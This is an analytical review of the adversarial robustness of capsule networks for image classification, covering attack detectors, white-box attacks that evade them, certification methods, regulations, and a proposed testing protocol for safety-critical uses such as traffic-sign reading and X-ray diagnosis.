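A detector of unusual images could also be useful when there is no attack. Qin and colleagues tested theirs on Corrupted MNIST, a set of digit images with 17 kinds of damage that do not seem to stop people from recognizing the digits. The table gives the error rate and the undetected rate for some kinds of damage.

| Corruption | Capsule network | CNN+CR | CNN+R |
|---|---|---|---|
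| None | 0.6%, 0.2% | 0.7%, 0.3% | 0.6%, 0.4% |
| Contrast | 92.0%, 0% | 72.0%, 32.6% | 73.4%, 49.4% |
| Fog | 83.7%, 0% | 66.0%, 0.5% | 65.6%, 0.1% |
| Frost | 70.6%, 0% | 37.6%, 0% | 36.2%, 0% |
| Gaussian blur | 10.3%, 4.1% | 6.7%, 4.2% | 8.9%, 6.4% |
| Rotation | 6.5%, 2.2% | 6.1%, 1.6% | 6.5%, 3.4% |

The capsule network's undetected rate never exceeded 4.1%. Its clearest advantage was on images with altered contrast, where a third to a half of all images fooled the CNNs and went undetected.

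But the capsule network also misread far more of the digits in fog and frost. A sign reader that fails in fog and raises an alarm each time is better than one that fails silently, but it would still be of little use to a driver. The undetected rate also ignores correctly classified digits that the detector flagged, so a detector that flagged every foggy image would score 0%. When the damage is mild, the reconstruction stays close to the input, and the detector missed about 40% of the errors on blurred digits and a third of those on rotated digits.

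### Uncertainty as a warning signal

A network could also raise an alarm when its prediction is uncertain. Killian, Goodwin and colleagues (2019), in *Kernelized Capsule Networks*, replaced the usual way of reading a class from the capsule lengths with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that judges new cases by their similarity to known ones. It compares the capsule outputs for an image, I(x), with those for a learned reference point z:

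$$k(x,z) = \exp\big(-\gamma\,\|I(x)-I(z)\|^2\big)$$

The similarity k is 1 if the outputs are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by γ. The model uses the similarities to 70 reference points to compute a probability for each class. The entropy of those probabilities is 0 if one class has all the probability and about 2.3 if ten classes are equally likely, so high entropy signals an unfamiliar image.

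Killian and colleagues compared entropy with reconstruction error as signals of a white-box FGSM attack. The score in the table is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image produces a stronger signal than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Network and signal | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capsule network, reconstruction error | 0.862 | 0.891 | 0.807 |
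| Kernelized network, reconstruction error | 0.907 | 0.927 | 0.892 |
| Kernelized network, entropy | 0.781 | 0.795 | 0.706 |
| Kernelized network without reconstruction, entropy | 0.886 | 0.569 | 0.758 |

The new classification layer improved detection, mostly by making reconstruction error a better signal. Entropy did worse because many clean images also have high entropy. Killian and colleagues conclude that entropy alone is not enough to detect an attack, though it might provide an early warning that the network's performance is degrading. FGSM is also a weak test of an uncertainty signal such as entropy, because a Carlini-Wagner attacker can require a margin of confidence in the wrong class, and confident predictions have low entropy.

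### An attack on the classifier and the detector

The reconstruction error is differentiable, so a white-box attacker can lower it in the same way as any other loss. Frosst and colleagues built a first version of such an attack in 2018, and Qin and colleagues a stronger one, the reconstructive attack. Each of its iterations has two stages. The first moves the image towards a wrong classification:

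$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_\epsilon\big(\delta + c\,\beta\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta\,\mathcal{L}(f(x+\delta),y))\big)$$

The second starts from the new δ and lowers the reconstruction error for whichever class the network now predicts:

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_\epsilon\big(\delta - c\,(1-\beta)\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta\,\|r(\mathbf{v}_{f(x+\delta)})-(x+\delta)\|_2)\big)$$

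Here c is the step size, and β, between 0 and 1, divides it between the two goals. With c = 0.01 and β = 0.5, each stage changes every pixel by 0.005. A pixel therefore changes by 0.01 in total if both stages move it in the same direction, and returns to its starting value if they move it in opposite directions.

For targeted attacks, Qin and colleagues also tried minimizing a weighted sum of the two losses in a single stage, which worked less well. This is probably because the loss with the larger gradient then determines which way most pixel values change, whereas separate stages devote part of the change to each loss.

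They tuned β for each network and dataset to maximize the undetected rate. The success rates and undetected rates with PGD as the underlying attack were as follows.

| Dataset | Goal | Capsule network | CNN+CR | CNN+R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Untargeted | 88.1%, 37.9% | 99.4%, 87.7% | 95.1%, 70.5% |
| | Targeted | 50.7%, 33.7% | 98.6%, 68.1% | 95.5%, 71.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Untargeted | 84.9%, 75.5% | 91.5%, 86.0% | 98.9%, 90.0% |
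| | Targeted | 53.7%, 29.8% | 78.1%, 72.0% | 94.6%, 88.4% |
| SVHN | Untargeted | 98.9%, 97.5% | 99.9%, 99.5% | 100%, 99.9% |
| | Targeted | 82.0%, 79.2% | 99.0%, 97.9% | 99.5%, 99.3% |

(For the targeted attack on CNN+CR with Fashion-MNIST, the paper's main text gives 89.8% and 84.4%. Its appendix lists those numbers for a different attack, so they are probably a copying error, and the table uses the appendix's figures.)

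The capsule network has the lowest undetected rate in every row, and under targeted attacks on the first two datasets its rate is less than half that of either CNN. These results are the best evidence that capsules improve detection.

The absolute numbers are much less encouraging. On SVHN, the untargeted attack succeeded on 98.9% of images, and on 97.5% of images it both succeeded and evaded the detector. The detector therefore flagged only about 1.4% of successful attacks, less than the 5% of clean images it flags by design.

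Qin and colleagues emphasize that attacks designed to evade the detector have a much lower success rate. On the capsule network this was true only for MNIST, where the success rate of targeted PGD fell from 86% to 50.7%. It fell from 55% to 53.7% on Fashion-MNIST and from 84% to 82.0% on SVHN. The success rate of the untargeted attack on SVHN barely fell.

They also attacked a CIFAR-10 capsule network that had a deeper reconstruction network and classified 92.2% of clean images correctly. The attack budget was the usual 8/255, and the results appear only as curves of the undetected rate against the false alarm rate. Black-box attacks went undetected much less often than white-box ones. The network that reconstructed the image from the winning capsule did best, DeepCaps did slightly worse, and a version that used all the capsules did worst. So tying the reconstruction to the predicted class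 helps. However, the CIFAR-10 test included no CNN, so it cannot show that capsules do better than CNNs on that dataset.

### Attacking the votes as well

The first stage of the reconstructive attack follows gradients through the routing, and these gradients may be misleading. Gu and colleagues replaced that stage with their Vote-Attack, which targets the votes directly, and left the second stage unchanged. The table compares the two versions of the untargeted PGD attack on the capsule network, again by success rate and undetected rate.

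| Dataset | First stage attacks the output capsules | First stage attacks the votes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 77.2%, 57.8% | 93.4%, 67.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.7%, 78.2% | 95.6%, 86.1% |
| SVHN | 97.8%, 94.7% | 100%, 96.8% |

On Fashion-MNIST, bypassing the routing reverses the ranking of the capsule network and CNN+CR. Under PGD, it raised the capsule network's undetected rate from 78.2% to 86.1%, compared with 81.2% for CNN+CR and 92.1% for CNN+R. The capsule network also did worse than CNN+CR under BIM (85.2% against 82.3%), but better under the single-step FGSM. The advantage of capsules in detection therefore depends, like their advantage in classification, on the attacker going through the routing. Gu and colleagues reported CNN baselines only for Fashion-MNIST, so it is unclear whether the ranking would also change on MNIST, where Qin and colleagues found a much wider gap.

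### Do the undetected images still show the original class?

An undetected adversarial image counts as a failure only if it still shows its original class. Frosst and colleagues argued in 2018 that many of the images that get past a capsule network's detector no longer do so. To keep the reconstruction error low, the attacker has to make the image resemble one that the network can reconstruct from the target class's capsule. If an attacker alters a house number 5 until the network classifies it as a 0 without detecting the attack, the image may also look like a 0 to people.

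Their pictures of such digits are weak evidence because the attack may have been allowed to change each pixel by any amount, which is enough to draw a new digit. The attack took 100 steps of 0.01. For the standard version of this attack, they set the budget to the step size times the number of steps. The same rule would give a budget of 1.0 here, the full range from black to white.

Qin and colleagues limited the attack budget to 25/255 and showed a random selection of SVHN attack images that targeted the class 0 and passed the detector. Many of those made against the capsule network looked like zeros, but those made against the CNNs rarely did. On Fashion-MNIST, the success of attacks on the capsule network, but not on the CNNs, depended strongly on how similar the original and target classes look. The researchers infer that capsule networks rely on features closer to those people use, though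 this was their own judgement of the pictures.

Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2020), in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks*, set out to strengthen the effect and test it on people. They call an attack deflected if the attacked image looks to people like the target class. Their network has additional capsules for the background and an extra training loss:

$$\ell_{cyc} = \mathcal{L}\big(f(r(\mathbf{v}_{f(x)})),\,f(x)\big)$$

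This cycle-consistency loss feeds the reconstruction back into the classifier and penalizes the network if the reconstruction gets a different label from the input. The system has three detectors and flags an image if any one of them objects:

- The global threshold detector is the one from the earlier papers.
- The local best detector flags an image if some losing capsule reconstructs it more accurately than the winning one.
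- The cycle-consistency detector flags an image if the classifier gives the image and its reconstruction different labels.

The last detector works only with the new loss. Without it, the detector flagged 33.46% of clean CIFAR-10 images.

The attack on this system again has two stages. The second minimizes a weighted sum of three terms, one for each detector. The best weights were 1 for the global threshold, 0 for the local best detector and 20 for cycle consistency. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 and a 5% false alarm rate, the undetected rate was 28.9%. Two earlier detectors, neither based on capsules, missed 97.8% and 98.4% of comparable attacks.

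Most of that improvement came from the classifier. The attack reached its target class on only 46.8% of images, and about 62% of those successes went undetected. All the attacks were targeted. Untargeted PGD fooled Gu and colleagues' capsule network more often than targeted PGD did, so an untargeted attack on the 2020 network might well have a higher undetected rate. Routing by agreement cannot explain the network's resistance on SVHN, because its capsule layer ran only one round of routing on that dataset.

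The human study used SVHN and a budget of 16/255. Qin and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and asked them which digit was closest to the centre of each picture. Five people labelled each of 1,500 images. People chose the target class for 69.7% of the black-box attacks that had fooled the network and passed all three detectors, compared with 14.3% of successful black-box attacks on a similar CNN without a detector.

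### How far deflection answers the objection

An image's true class can change within a perturbation budget. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes altered MNIST digits that stayed within the norm bounds of robust classifiers but that people labeled differently from the originals. The classifiers kept the old label and were therefore wrong. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) makes the same argument. Both papers used a deliberate search for such images, so they do not show how often an ordinary attack produces them.

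On SVHN, the human study suggests that few black-box attacks would succeed. Black-box versions of the attack on all three detectors made the network predict the target class on 37.0% of images. If 69.7% of those were deflected, meaning that they also looked like the target class to people, only about 11% of the attacked images would have fooled the network without looking like the target, even if the detectors had caught none of them.

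White-box attacks are harder to defend against, and people labelled a smaller share as the target class. The 2020 paper gives that share only in a chart. It describes the 69.7% both as a share of the images on which all labellers agreed and as a share of all undetected black-box attacks. If the figure excludes images on which labellers disagreed, the share of all undetected black-box attacks that were deflected is below 69.7%.

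Qin and colleagues acknowledge that attacked CIFAR-10 images do not reliably resemble the target class. They show one hand-picked deflected example per class, at a budget of 25/255, which is three times the budget in their main test. Deflection therefore does not explain away the 28.9% undetected rate.

There was no human study of the capsule network on MNIST. With a budget of 0.3, fully white pixels stay at 0.7 or brighter and black pixels stay at 0.3 or darker, so an attacker cannot erase a stroke, but adding faint grey marks might change how some people read a digit. Without a human study, it is unknown how much of the 37.9% undetected rate is due to such changes.

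Gu and colleagues looked at undetected SVHN images made with a smaller budget, about 12/255. Some had turned into the target digit, but others had not, especially images with a large digit or thin strokes. The researchers saw no obvious difference between images from attacks on the output capsules and on the votes. This informal evidence suggests that the additional images the Vote-Attack gets past the detector do not evade it by looking more like the target.

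Deflection is also less useful in driving than in research. If an attacker alters the camera image of a stop sign until people would also read it as a speed limit sign, the network classifies the image as a person would. But the junction still has a stop sign, and the car may not stop.

Detectors have a poor record once other researchers attack them. Qin and colleagues mention one that caught 99% of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 until a later attack reduced its detection rate to less than 2%. A brief search in October 2026 found no attempt by other researchers to break the 2020 capsule network, so its results depend on the attack its designers built.

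### False alarms when attacks are rare

The value of an alarm depends on how common attacks are. If a share p of all inputs are attacks, and the detector flags a share D of the attacks and a share F of the clean inputs, then

$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{pD}{pD+(1-p)F}$$

Suppose one input in 1,000 is an attack, and the detector catches every attack but also flags 5% of clean inputs, the false alarm rate in these papers. Out of a million inputs, it would flag all 1,000 attacks and 49,950 of the 999,000 clean inputs, so only about 2% of its alarms would be real. A camera that classifies 30 images per second would produce an average of 1.5 false alarms per second, probably in bursts, since consecutive images are similar.

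A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting* (2025), which concerns attacks on networks of connected devices, sets its threshold at the 99th percentile of clean reconstruction errors. With 1% false alarms and perfect detection, about 9% of the alarms in the example would be real. For half of them to be real, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.1%. But raising the threshold lets more attacks through, and the undetected rates for capsule networks were already high at a 5% false alarm rate.

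The same detector's alarms are more reliable during a sustained attack. If one input in ten is an attack, about 69% of the alarms are real, again assuming that the detector misses none. An operator could therefore watch for a sudden rise in alarms instead of reacting to each one, but that would not help against an attacker who needs only one image to succeed.

### Pixel distance on natural images

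All these detectors except the cycle-consistency one compare an image with its reconstruction pixel by pixel, which is a poor way to compare the content of natural photographs. An extreme example is a pattern of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide. If the reconstruction is perfect but shifted sideways by one pixel, every value is wrong by 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attack with a budget of 8/255 changes each value by at most 0.031, so this harmless shift produces an L2 distance about 32 times the largest the attack can produce. Real textures such as grass or gravel are less extreme, but a reconstruction network that blurs them makes large errors on clean images. The detection threshold then has to be high enough to accept those images, which makes it easier for attacked images to stay below it.

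Qin and colleagues blamed this weakness for the high undetected rates on SVHN. In 2018, Frosst and colleagues expected pixel distance to fail on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but the 2019 paper includes CIFAR-10 among the datasets where pixel distance roughly matches similarity of content. Qin and colleagues still expected trouble with ImageNet and suggested finding a better measure of similarity.

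Backgrounds cause a second difficulty. A capsule for "dog" should encode the dog, but detection requires it to reproduce the lawn and the fence too. Qin and colleagues called this approach misguided for images with several objects. The 2020 network addresses the problem with background capsules, which pass information about the rest of the scene to the reconstruction network. These capsules might also help an attacker, because they feed the reconstruction network whichever class is predicted and could carry details of the original object.

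Newer detectors outside the capsule literature measure where reconstruction errors occur instead of relying on the total pixel error. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) trains small networks to reconstruct a classifier's hidden layers from its final one, and gives a higher score when the errors are concentrated in a few layers. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) measures how much of the error falls in the part of a data packet that the attacker is known to alter. The packet method has no direct equivalent for photographs because an attacker with an L∞ budget can change every pixel. Reconstructing hidden layers would be easier to adapt to a capsule network, for example by predicting the primary capsules from the winning class capsule. However, an attacker could also lower that error by gradient descent.

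## The evidence needed before safety-critical use

How robust a capsule network has to be depends on what happens when it is wrong. Researchers have proposed capsule networks for reading traffic signs, diagnosing disease from X-rays, classifying satellite photographs and detecting manipulated images. They tested these networks on stored images and did not describe any products in use.

### What a wrong output costs

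In *SeVuC*, Marchisio and colleagues recommend capsule networks for systems such as self-driving cars, partly because training data for these systems may be scarce. Their capsule network misclassified 2.4% of clean traffic-sign test images, or about 300 of 12,630. They also moved, rotated and resized a single image of a stop sign. When the image was shifted four pixels in each direction, the capsule network and both CNNs classified it as a yield sign. When it was enlarged by half, the capsule network classified it as a road works sign. Accuracy counts these two errors equally, but the second could be more dangerous because a car that expects road works may drive straight through the junction, whereas one that yields at least slows down.

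Accuracy has the same weakness in medicine. In Caramia's thesis, DeepCaps correctly classified 93.3% of the chest X-rays in a COVID-19 dataset, and ResNet50 90.9%. A missed infection delays treatment and exposes other people, while a false alarm usually leads to another test. If 5% of patients were infected, a network that classified every X-ray as healthy would be 95% accurate. Caramia's robustness results are also robust accuracies, so they do not show which error an attacker could cause more easily.

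Nguyen and colleagues suggest using their deepfake detector for forensic work, where a missed forgery could become false evidence and a false alarm could discredit a genuine photograph. In a test without adversarial attacks, on equal numbers of real and edited images from the Open Images collection, the detector caught 95.7% of the edited images and was 92.5% accurate overall, so it must have wrongly flagged about 10.7% of the real ones. When they trained it on one collection and tested it on two others, again without attacks, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 70%.

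### What the main studies tested

In a further experiment, which is directly relevant to cars, Marchisio, Caramia and colleagues (2022) drew artificial rain, snow and hail onto small photographs and gave them to a capsule network (*fakeWeather*). The table compares this experiment with six other studies, and its fourth column shows whether each attack exploited the design of the capsule network or its detector.

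| Study | Images attacked | Attacks | Adaptive attack | Adversarially trained CNN | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michels and colleagues | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner, boundary, DeepFool, universal | No | No | None reported |
| Gu and colleagues, Vote-Attack | Mainly CIFAR-10 and SVHN | Six gradient-based attacks | On the votes and the detector | Yes | Five |
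| Marchisio and colleagues, *fakeWeather* | CIFAR-10 | Weather masks | No | None reported | None reported |
| Marchisio and colleagues, *SeVuC* | GTSRB, CIFAR-10 | One query-based attack | No | None reported | None reported |
| Marchisio and colleagues, *RobCaps* | MNIST, GTSRB, CIFAR-10 | PGD, Carlini-Wagner | No | No, only DeepCaps | None reported |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Edited photographs | FGSM, PGD, transfer | No | None reported | None reported |
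| Hu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | FGSM, BIM | No | No CNN in the test | Best result only |

None of these studies reports testing a network on photographs of printed attacks, and none offers a certificate of robustness. Only Gu and colleagues combined an adaptive attack, an adversarially trained CNN and repeated runs. Their main datasets show house numbers, animals and vehicles, which match none of the proposed uses. The two studies with traffic signs include none of these three safeguards.

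Caramia tried the Vote-Attack on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs. At a budget of 0.04, PGD reduced accuracy to 0.19% when it targeted the output capsules and to 0.17% when it targeted the votes. Both results are close to zero, so the test cannot show how much targeting the votes adds on a harder dataset.

The deepfake results look stronger than the attack justifies. Nguyen and colleagues report that their detector still caught 96.8% of edited images under ten-step PGD with a budget of 0.005. But their step size was 0.008, larger than the whole budget, so the first step moves each pixel to the edge of the permitted range and produces the same image as FGSM. Later steps are too coarse to search that range carefully. If the gradient changes sign for a pixel at +0.005, the pixel jumps to −0.003, then to −0.005 on the next step if the sign stays the same.

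The results for the other detectors confirm that there was a problem with the PGD attack, which did less damage than FGSM on four of the five. One detector caught 15.3% of edited images under FGSM and 51.0% under PGD. An attacker who kept the best image from all ten PGD steps would have done at least as much damage as with FGSM, because FGSM's image is among them. The capsule detector's 96.8% may therefore fall under a properly tuned attack, and nobody has tried an attack that targets the detector's votes.

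### Artificial weather and real stickers

The weather attack requires knowing only the size of the image, and it applies the same mask to every picture. Marchisio and colleagues drew rain as crosses, short lines and pairs of light grey pixels, with more of them towards the bottom corners. They drew snow as single near-white pixels, and hail as clusters of eight. According to their published procedure, the snow mask covers about 150 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image. A person would see the changes at once, but might take them for dirt on the lens.

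They tested 200 images and reported the share that each network misclassified. The table gives the remaining accuracy.

| Network | No mask, full test set | Rain | Snow | Hail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 74.9% | 28% | 24.5% | 17.5% |
| ResNet-32 | 92.3% | 33% | 20.5% | 21.5% |
| Capsule network | 79.8% | 64% | 70% | 37% |

The result favors the capsule network, which started 12.5 points behind ResNet-32 and finished well ahead under every mask. With 200 images, each accuracy has a sampling error of about 3 points, which is too small to explain the gaps. Variation between masks might explain them, since the test used only one mask for each kind of weather. The experiment also compares three quite different networks, so it does not show that capsules caused the gaps. The ranking also contrasts with Qin and colleagues' results on digits in fog and frost, where the capsule network made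 more errors than the CNNs.

The weather masks are a poor simulation of water on a camera lens. *AdvRain* (2023), which introduces a rival attack using simulated raindrops, criticizes them as "unrealistic and pixelated". On networks trained with larger photographs, the raindrop attack reached a success rate of 65%, compared with 37% for the masks at the same measured similarity to the original image. Both methods alter image files, and an attacker who can overwrite pixels between a car's camera and its classifier could use a stronger attack. Artificial weather is therefore more useful as a rough check of performance in real weather.

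Someone who wants to mislead a car's sign reader would more likely change the sign itself. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) lists 14 physical attacks on sign detection, which use stickers, patches, printed images, projected light and shadows. The list also includes the weather masks, under stickers, although Marchisio and colleagues only changed pixel values. A sticker needs a different test from the ones in the capsule literature because it can change a small area completely, and it has to keep working as the car approaches and the sign grows, tilts and moves across the image.

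### Larger images

Most of the attacks on capsule networks used images of 28 to 64 pixels a side. Caramia describes his satellite and X-ray datasets as high-resolution, but memory limits can force researchers to shrink such images. He gives the example of a reduction from 256 × 256 to 32 × 32 pixels, which discards 98% of the pixels. A small shadow on an X-ray or a distant sign could disappear before the network receives the image.

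The fully connected capsule layer is one reason for the memory problem. At 256 × 256 pixels, the layout from the Vote-Attack experiments would produce 64 times as many primary capsules, and its transformation matrices would grow from about 1.3 million numbers to about 84 million. Designers can avoid this growth by sharing matrices between positions or by shrinking the feature maps first, but either change creates a different network that would need its own robustness tests.

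Nguyen and colleagues used larger inputs, of 320 × 320 pixels, but a large pretrained CNN first turns each picture into 768 numbers. The capsules work with those numbers plus the text and frequency features. An attack on this system therefore mostly tests the pretrained CNN and provides little evidence about a network whose capsules process a large image from the early layers onwards.

### Certified robustness

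A certificate of adversarial robustness covers every perturbation within a stated budget, including those that no attack has found. A brief search in October 2026 found no such certificate for a capsule network. *Building Deep Equivariant Capsule Networks* (Venkataraman, Balasubramanian and Sarma, 2020) notes that capsule networks generally lack provable equivariance and changes the design to provide it. However, equivariance concerns movements of the object and does not limit the effect of an arbitrary small change to the pixels.

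Researchers have certified other networks in two main ways, according to *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023). The deterministic method uses the Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a network's output can change. Suppose that the score of the predicted class leads the strongest rival by m, and that a perturbation of length ‖δ‖ can change this lead by at most L‖δ‖. Then no perturbation shorter than

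$$r = \frac{m}{L}$$

can change the prediction. This method is efficient enough for the full ImageNet dataset.

For a capsule network that uses capsule lengths as scores, the lead m is always below 1. If the lead is 0.8, certifying a radius of 0.5 requires an L of 1.6 or less. Squashing is easy to bound, because the slope of s²/(1 + s²) never exceeds about 0.65. Routing is harder to bound, because changing the image alters both the votes and their weights, and a change in a weight has more effect when the vote it multiplies is longer. Ordinary training does not keep the transformation matrices small, so votes can be long and the bound can be too loose to be useful. Fixing the routing weights or limiting the length of votes would probably help.

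Randomized smoothing avoids this problem because it needs only the network's answers. The tester adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of an image and takes the most frequent answer as the prediction. In the form that Jeremy Cohen and colleagues published in 2019, the certified L2 radius is

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

where $p_A$ is a lower limit on the probability of the most frequent answer, $p_B$ is an upper limit on that of the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.32. The guarantee holds with a high probability that the tester chooses, since the limits come from a finite number of noisy copies. Nothing in this procedure depends on the architecture, so anyone with a trained capsule network could apply it today, although the network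 would have to be trained to tolerate the noise.

Even a sound certificate may cover the wrong threat. A sticker over 5% of a 32 × 32 colour image changes about 51 pixels. If it changes each pixel's three colour values by 0.5, the perturbation's L2 norm is about 6.2, nearly 20 times the radius in the example.

### Rules and standards

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime. It names adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err, and requires measures to prevent, detect and respond to them where appropriate. It sets no minimum robust accuracy. As adopted in 2024, the article applied directly to medical devices that need an outside assessment. Cars came under separate vehicle-approval rules, which had to take the requirement into account.

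The technical standards concern methods more than pass marks. ISO/IEC 24029 covers assessing the robustness of neural networks, and its second part, from 2023, covers formal methods, which include deterministic certificates. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance of January 2025 lists model evasion, meaning inputs crafted to mislead a model, among the cybersecurity risks. A manufacturer still has to set an acceptable failure rate for its own system and show that the system does not exceed it.

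### A test protocol

The steps below are in order because each depends on decisions or results from the ones before it.

1. Derive the threat model from the use. For a sign reader, the likely attacker can alter a sign but not the camera's pixels. For an X-ray system, it may be someone with access to stored files who profits from a particular diagnosis. A forger controls the whole image and may be able to query the detector many times. The developers should then list the most harmful errors and set a maximum rate for each. If nobody can justify such a rate, or if the network already exceeds it on clean images, deployment should stop here.

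2. Train the alternatives. These should include an adversarially trained CNN of similar size and clean accuracy. If this CNN is at least as robust in the later steps, there is no safety reason to choose the capsule network.

3. Run the attacks. The set should include AutoAttack, a minimum-norm attack, the Vote-Attack, attacks that need only queries, and examples transferred from a CNN, and the network must withstand all of them on an image. Deployment should stop if the rate of any listed error exceeds its maximum within the chosen budget.

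4. Check the results for the warning signs of obfuscated gradients, such as transferred examples that beat a white-box attack. Such a sign does not prove that the network is weak, but deployment should wait until the testers have repaired the attacks and repeated the third step.

5. Attack the classifier and the detector together. The attacker should know the detector's threshold, and the tester should set that threshold at a false alarm rate that operators can tolerate, which may be far below the usual 5%. The attacks should again include one on the votes. Deployment should stop if the undetected rate exceeds the maximum for harmful errors. It should also stop if the system has no safe response to an alarm, such as handing the decision to a person who has time to make it.

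6. Repeat the training at least five times and attack every resulting network. Reporting only the best one flatters the design. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of five runs is on average about 1.2 points above the mean. The average describes the design, but a car contains one particular trained network. That network must pass the tests itself, and large differences between runs are a reason to stop, because the next software update might install a worse one.

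7. Report intervals and compare their unfavourable end with the maximum rate. With 500 images and a robust accuracy near 50%, the 95% interval is about ±4.4 points. With 10,000 images it is about ±1 point. Rare errors need larger samples. If a test finds no failures, the number of independent trials needed to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p is

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

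A limit of 1 in 1,000 requires about 3,000 independent trials, and thirty frames of the same sign do not count as 30 of them. Deployment should stop if the sample is too small to rule out an unacceptable rate, even when the observed rate looks good.

8. Test under realistic conditions with the real camera. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) describes an evaluation that combines natural corruptions such as noise and blur, shifts and rotations, adversarial perturbations and a check for excessive reliance on texture. A sign reader also needs printed and stickered signs, photographed at different distances and angles, in rain, in low sun and at night. The tester should count failures per approach to a sign as well as per frame, because a car may act on several frames. Deployment should stop if ordinary weather pushes any harmful error above its limit, or if a sticker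 fools the system repeatedly on a normal approach.

The digital tests come before the physical ones because they cost less and can rule a network out early. A network that passes them still needs the physical tests in the eighth step, because robustness to pixel changes within a set limit is weak evidence of robustness to stickers or rain.

### What the tests would cost

Gu and colleagues measured 0.47 seconds per PGD example on a V100, a graphics card from 2017. At that speed, attacking all 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set would take about 80 minutes, so computing time does not explain why the existing tests are so small.

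The table extends their timings to the larger items in the protocol. The adversarial training estimate is based on 80 passes through 50,000 images, with eight PGD steps and one training step each time. The smoothing estimate is based on 100,000 noisy copies of each of 500 images, and on the assumption that computing an output takes a third as long as a full PGD step.

| Task on one V100 | Capsule network | ResNet-18 |
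|---|---|---|
| PGD, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner on 10,000 images | 4.7 hours | 2.6 hours |
| The same attacks on the votes | 3.2 hours | – |
| Adversarial training, one run | 94 hours | 65 hours |
| Randomized smoothing, 500 images | 44 hours | 30 hours |

Training and attacking five networks of each type would take about 850 hours on one card, nearly all of it for adversarial training. The same work would take about four and a half days on eight V100s, the hardware Nguyen and colleagues used for their detector. Running ten times as many attacks would add 470 hours on one card. These figures are rough because the time per image depends on how many images the card processes at once.

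Some searches are much slower. With 20 values of the constant c and 1,000 steps for each, the Carlini-Wagner attack would need about three minutes per image, or 26 hours for 500 images. Larger images would also add time. An image of 256 × 256 pixels has 64 times as many pixels as one of 32 × 32. If computing time grew in proportion, PGD on 10,000 images would take three and a half days instead of 79 minutes. A car maker could still manage that, but it would be harder for a student with one graphics card.

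The physical tests would probably cost more than the digital ones. At three minutes per photograph, 3,000 independent trials of one type of sticker under one set of conditions would take 150 hours of staff time. Testing ten such combinations would take 1,500 hours, not including analysis.

### Whether the effort belongs elsewhere

Someone could accept this protocol and still object to spending money on testing capsule networks. CNNs and transformers are much more widely used, so finding a weakness in one of them protects more people. The tools for testing them are also more developed. Researchers have already computed robustness certificates for other architectures on ImageNet and built physical attacks for many image recognition tasks. In the most careful comparison of adversarially trained networks, capsules gave no measurable benefit. On this view, a laboratory with 850 hours of computing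 time should use them to test networks that people already depend on.

This is a good argument about research priorities, and it applies most strongly to the physical tests, which make little sense until somebody has a capsule-based product. It is weaker against the digital comparison, because a few days of computing could resolve a disagreement that has lasted since 2018, and a clear negative result would save other groups from building on the idea.

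The argument does not help a company that has already chosen a capsule network. Evidence about CNNs does not apply to capsule networks, because ordinary attacks missed many adversarial examples that an attack on the votes found. The company would have to develop and maintain its own attacks for an architecture that few outside researchers examine, and this extra work is a reason against choosing capsules.
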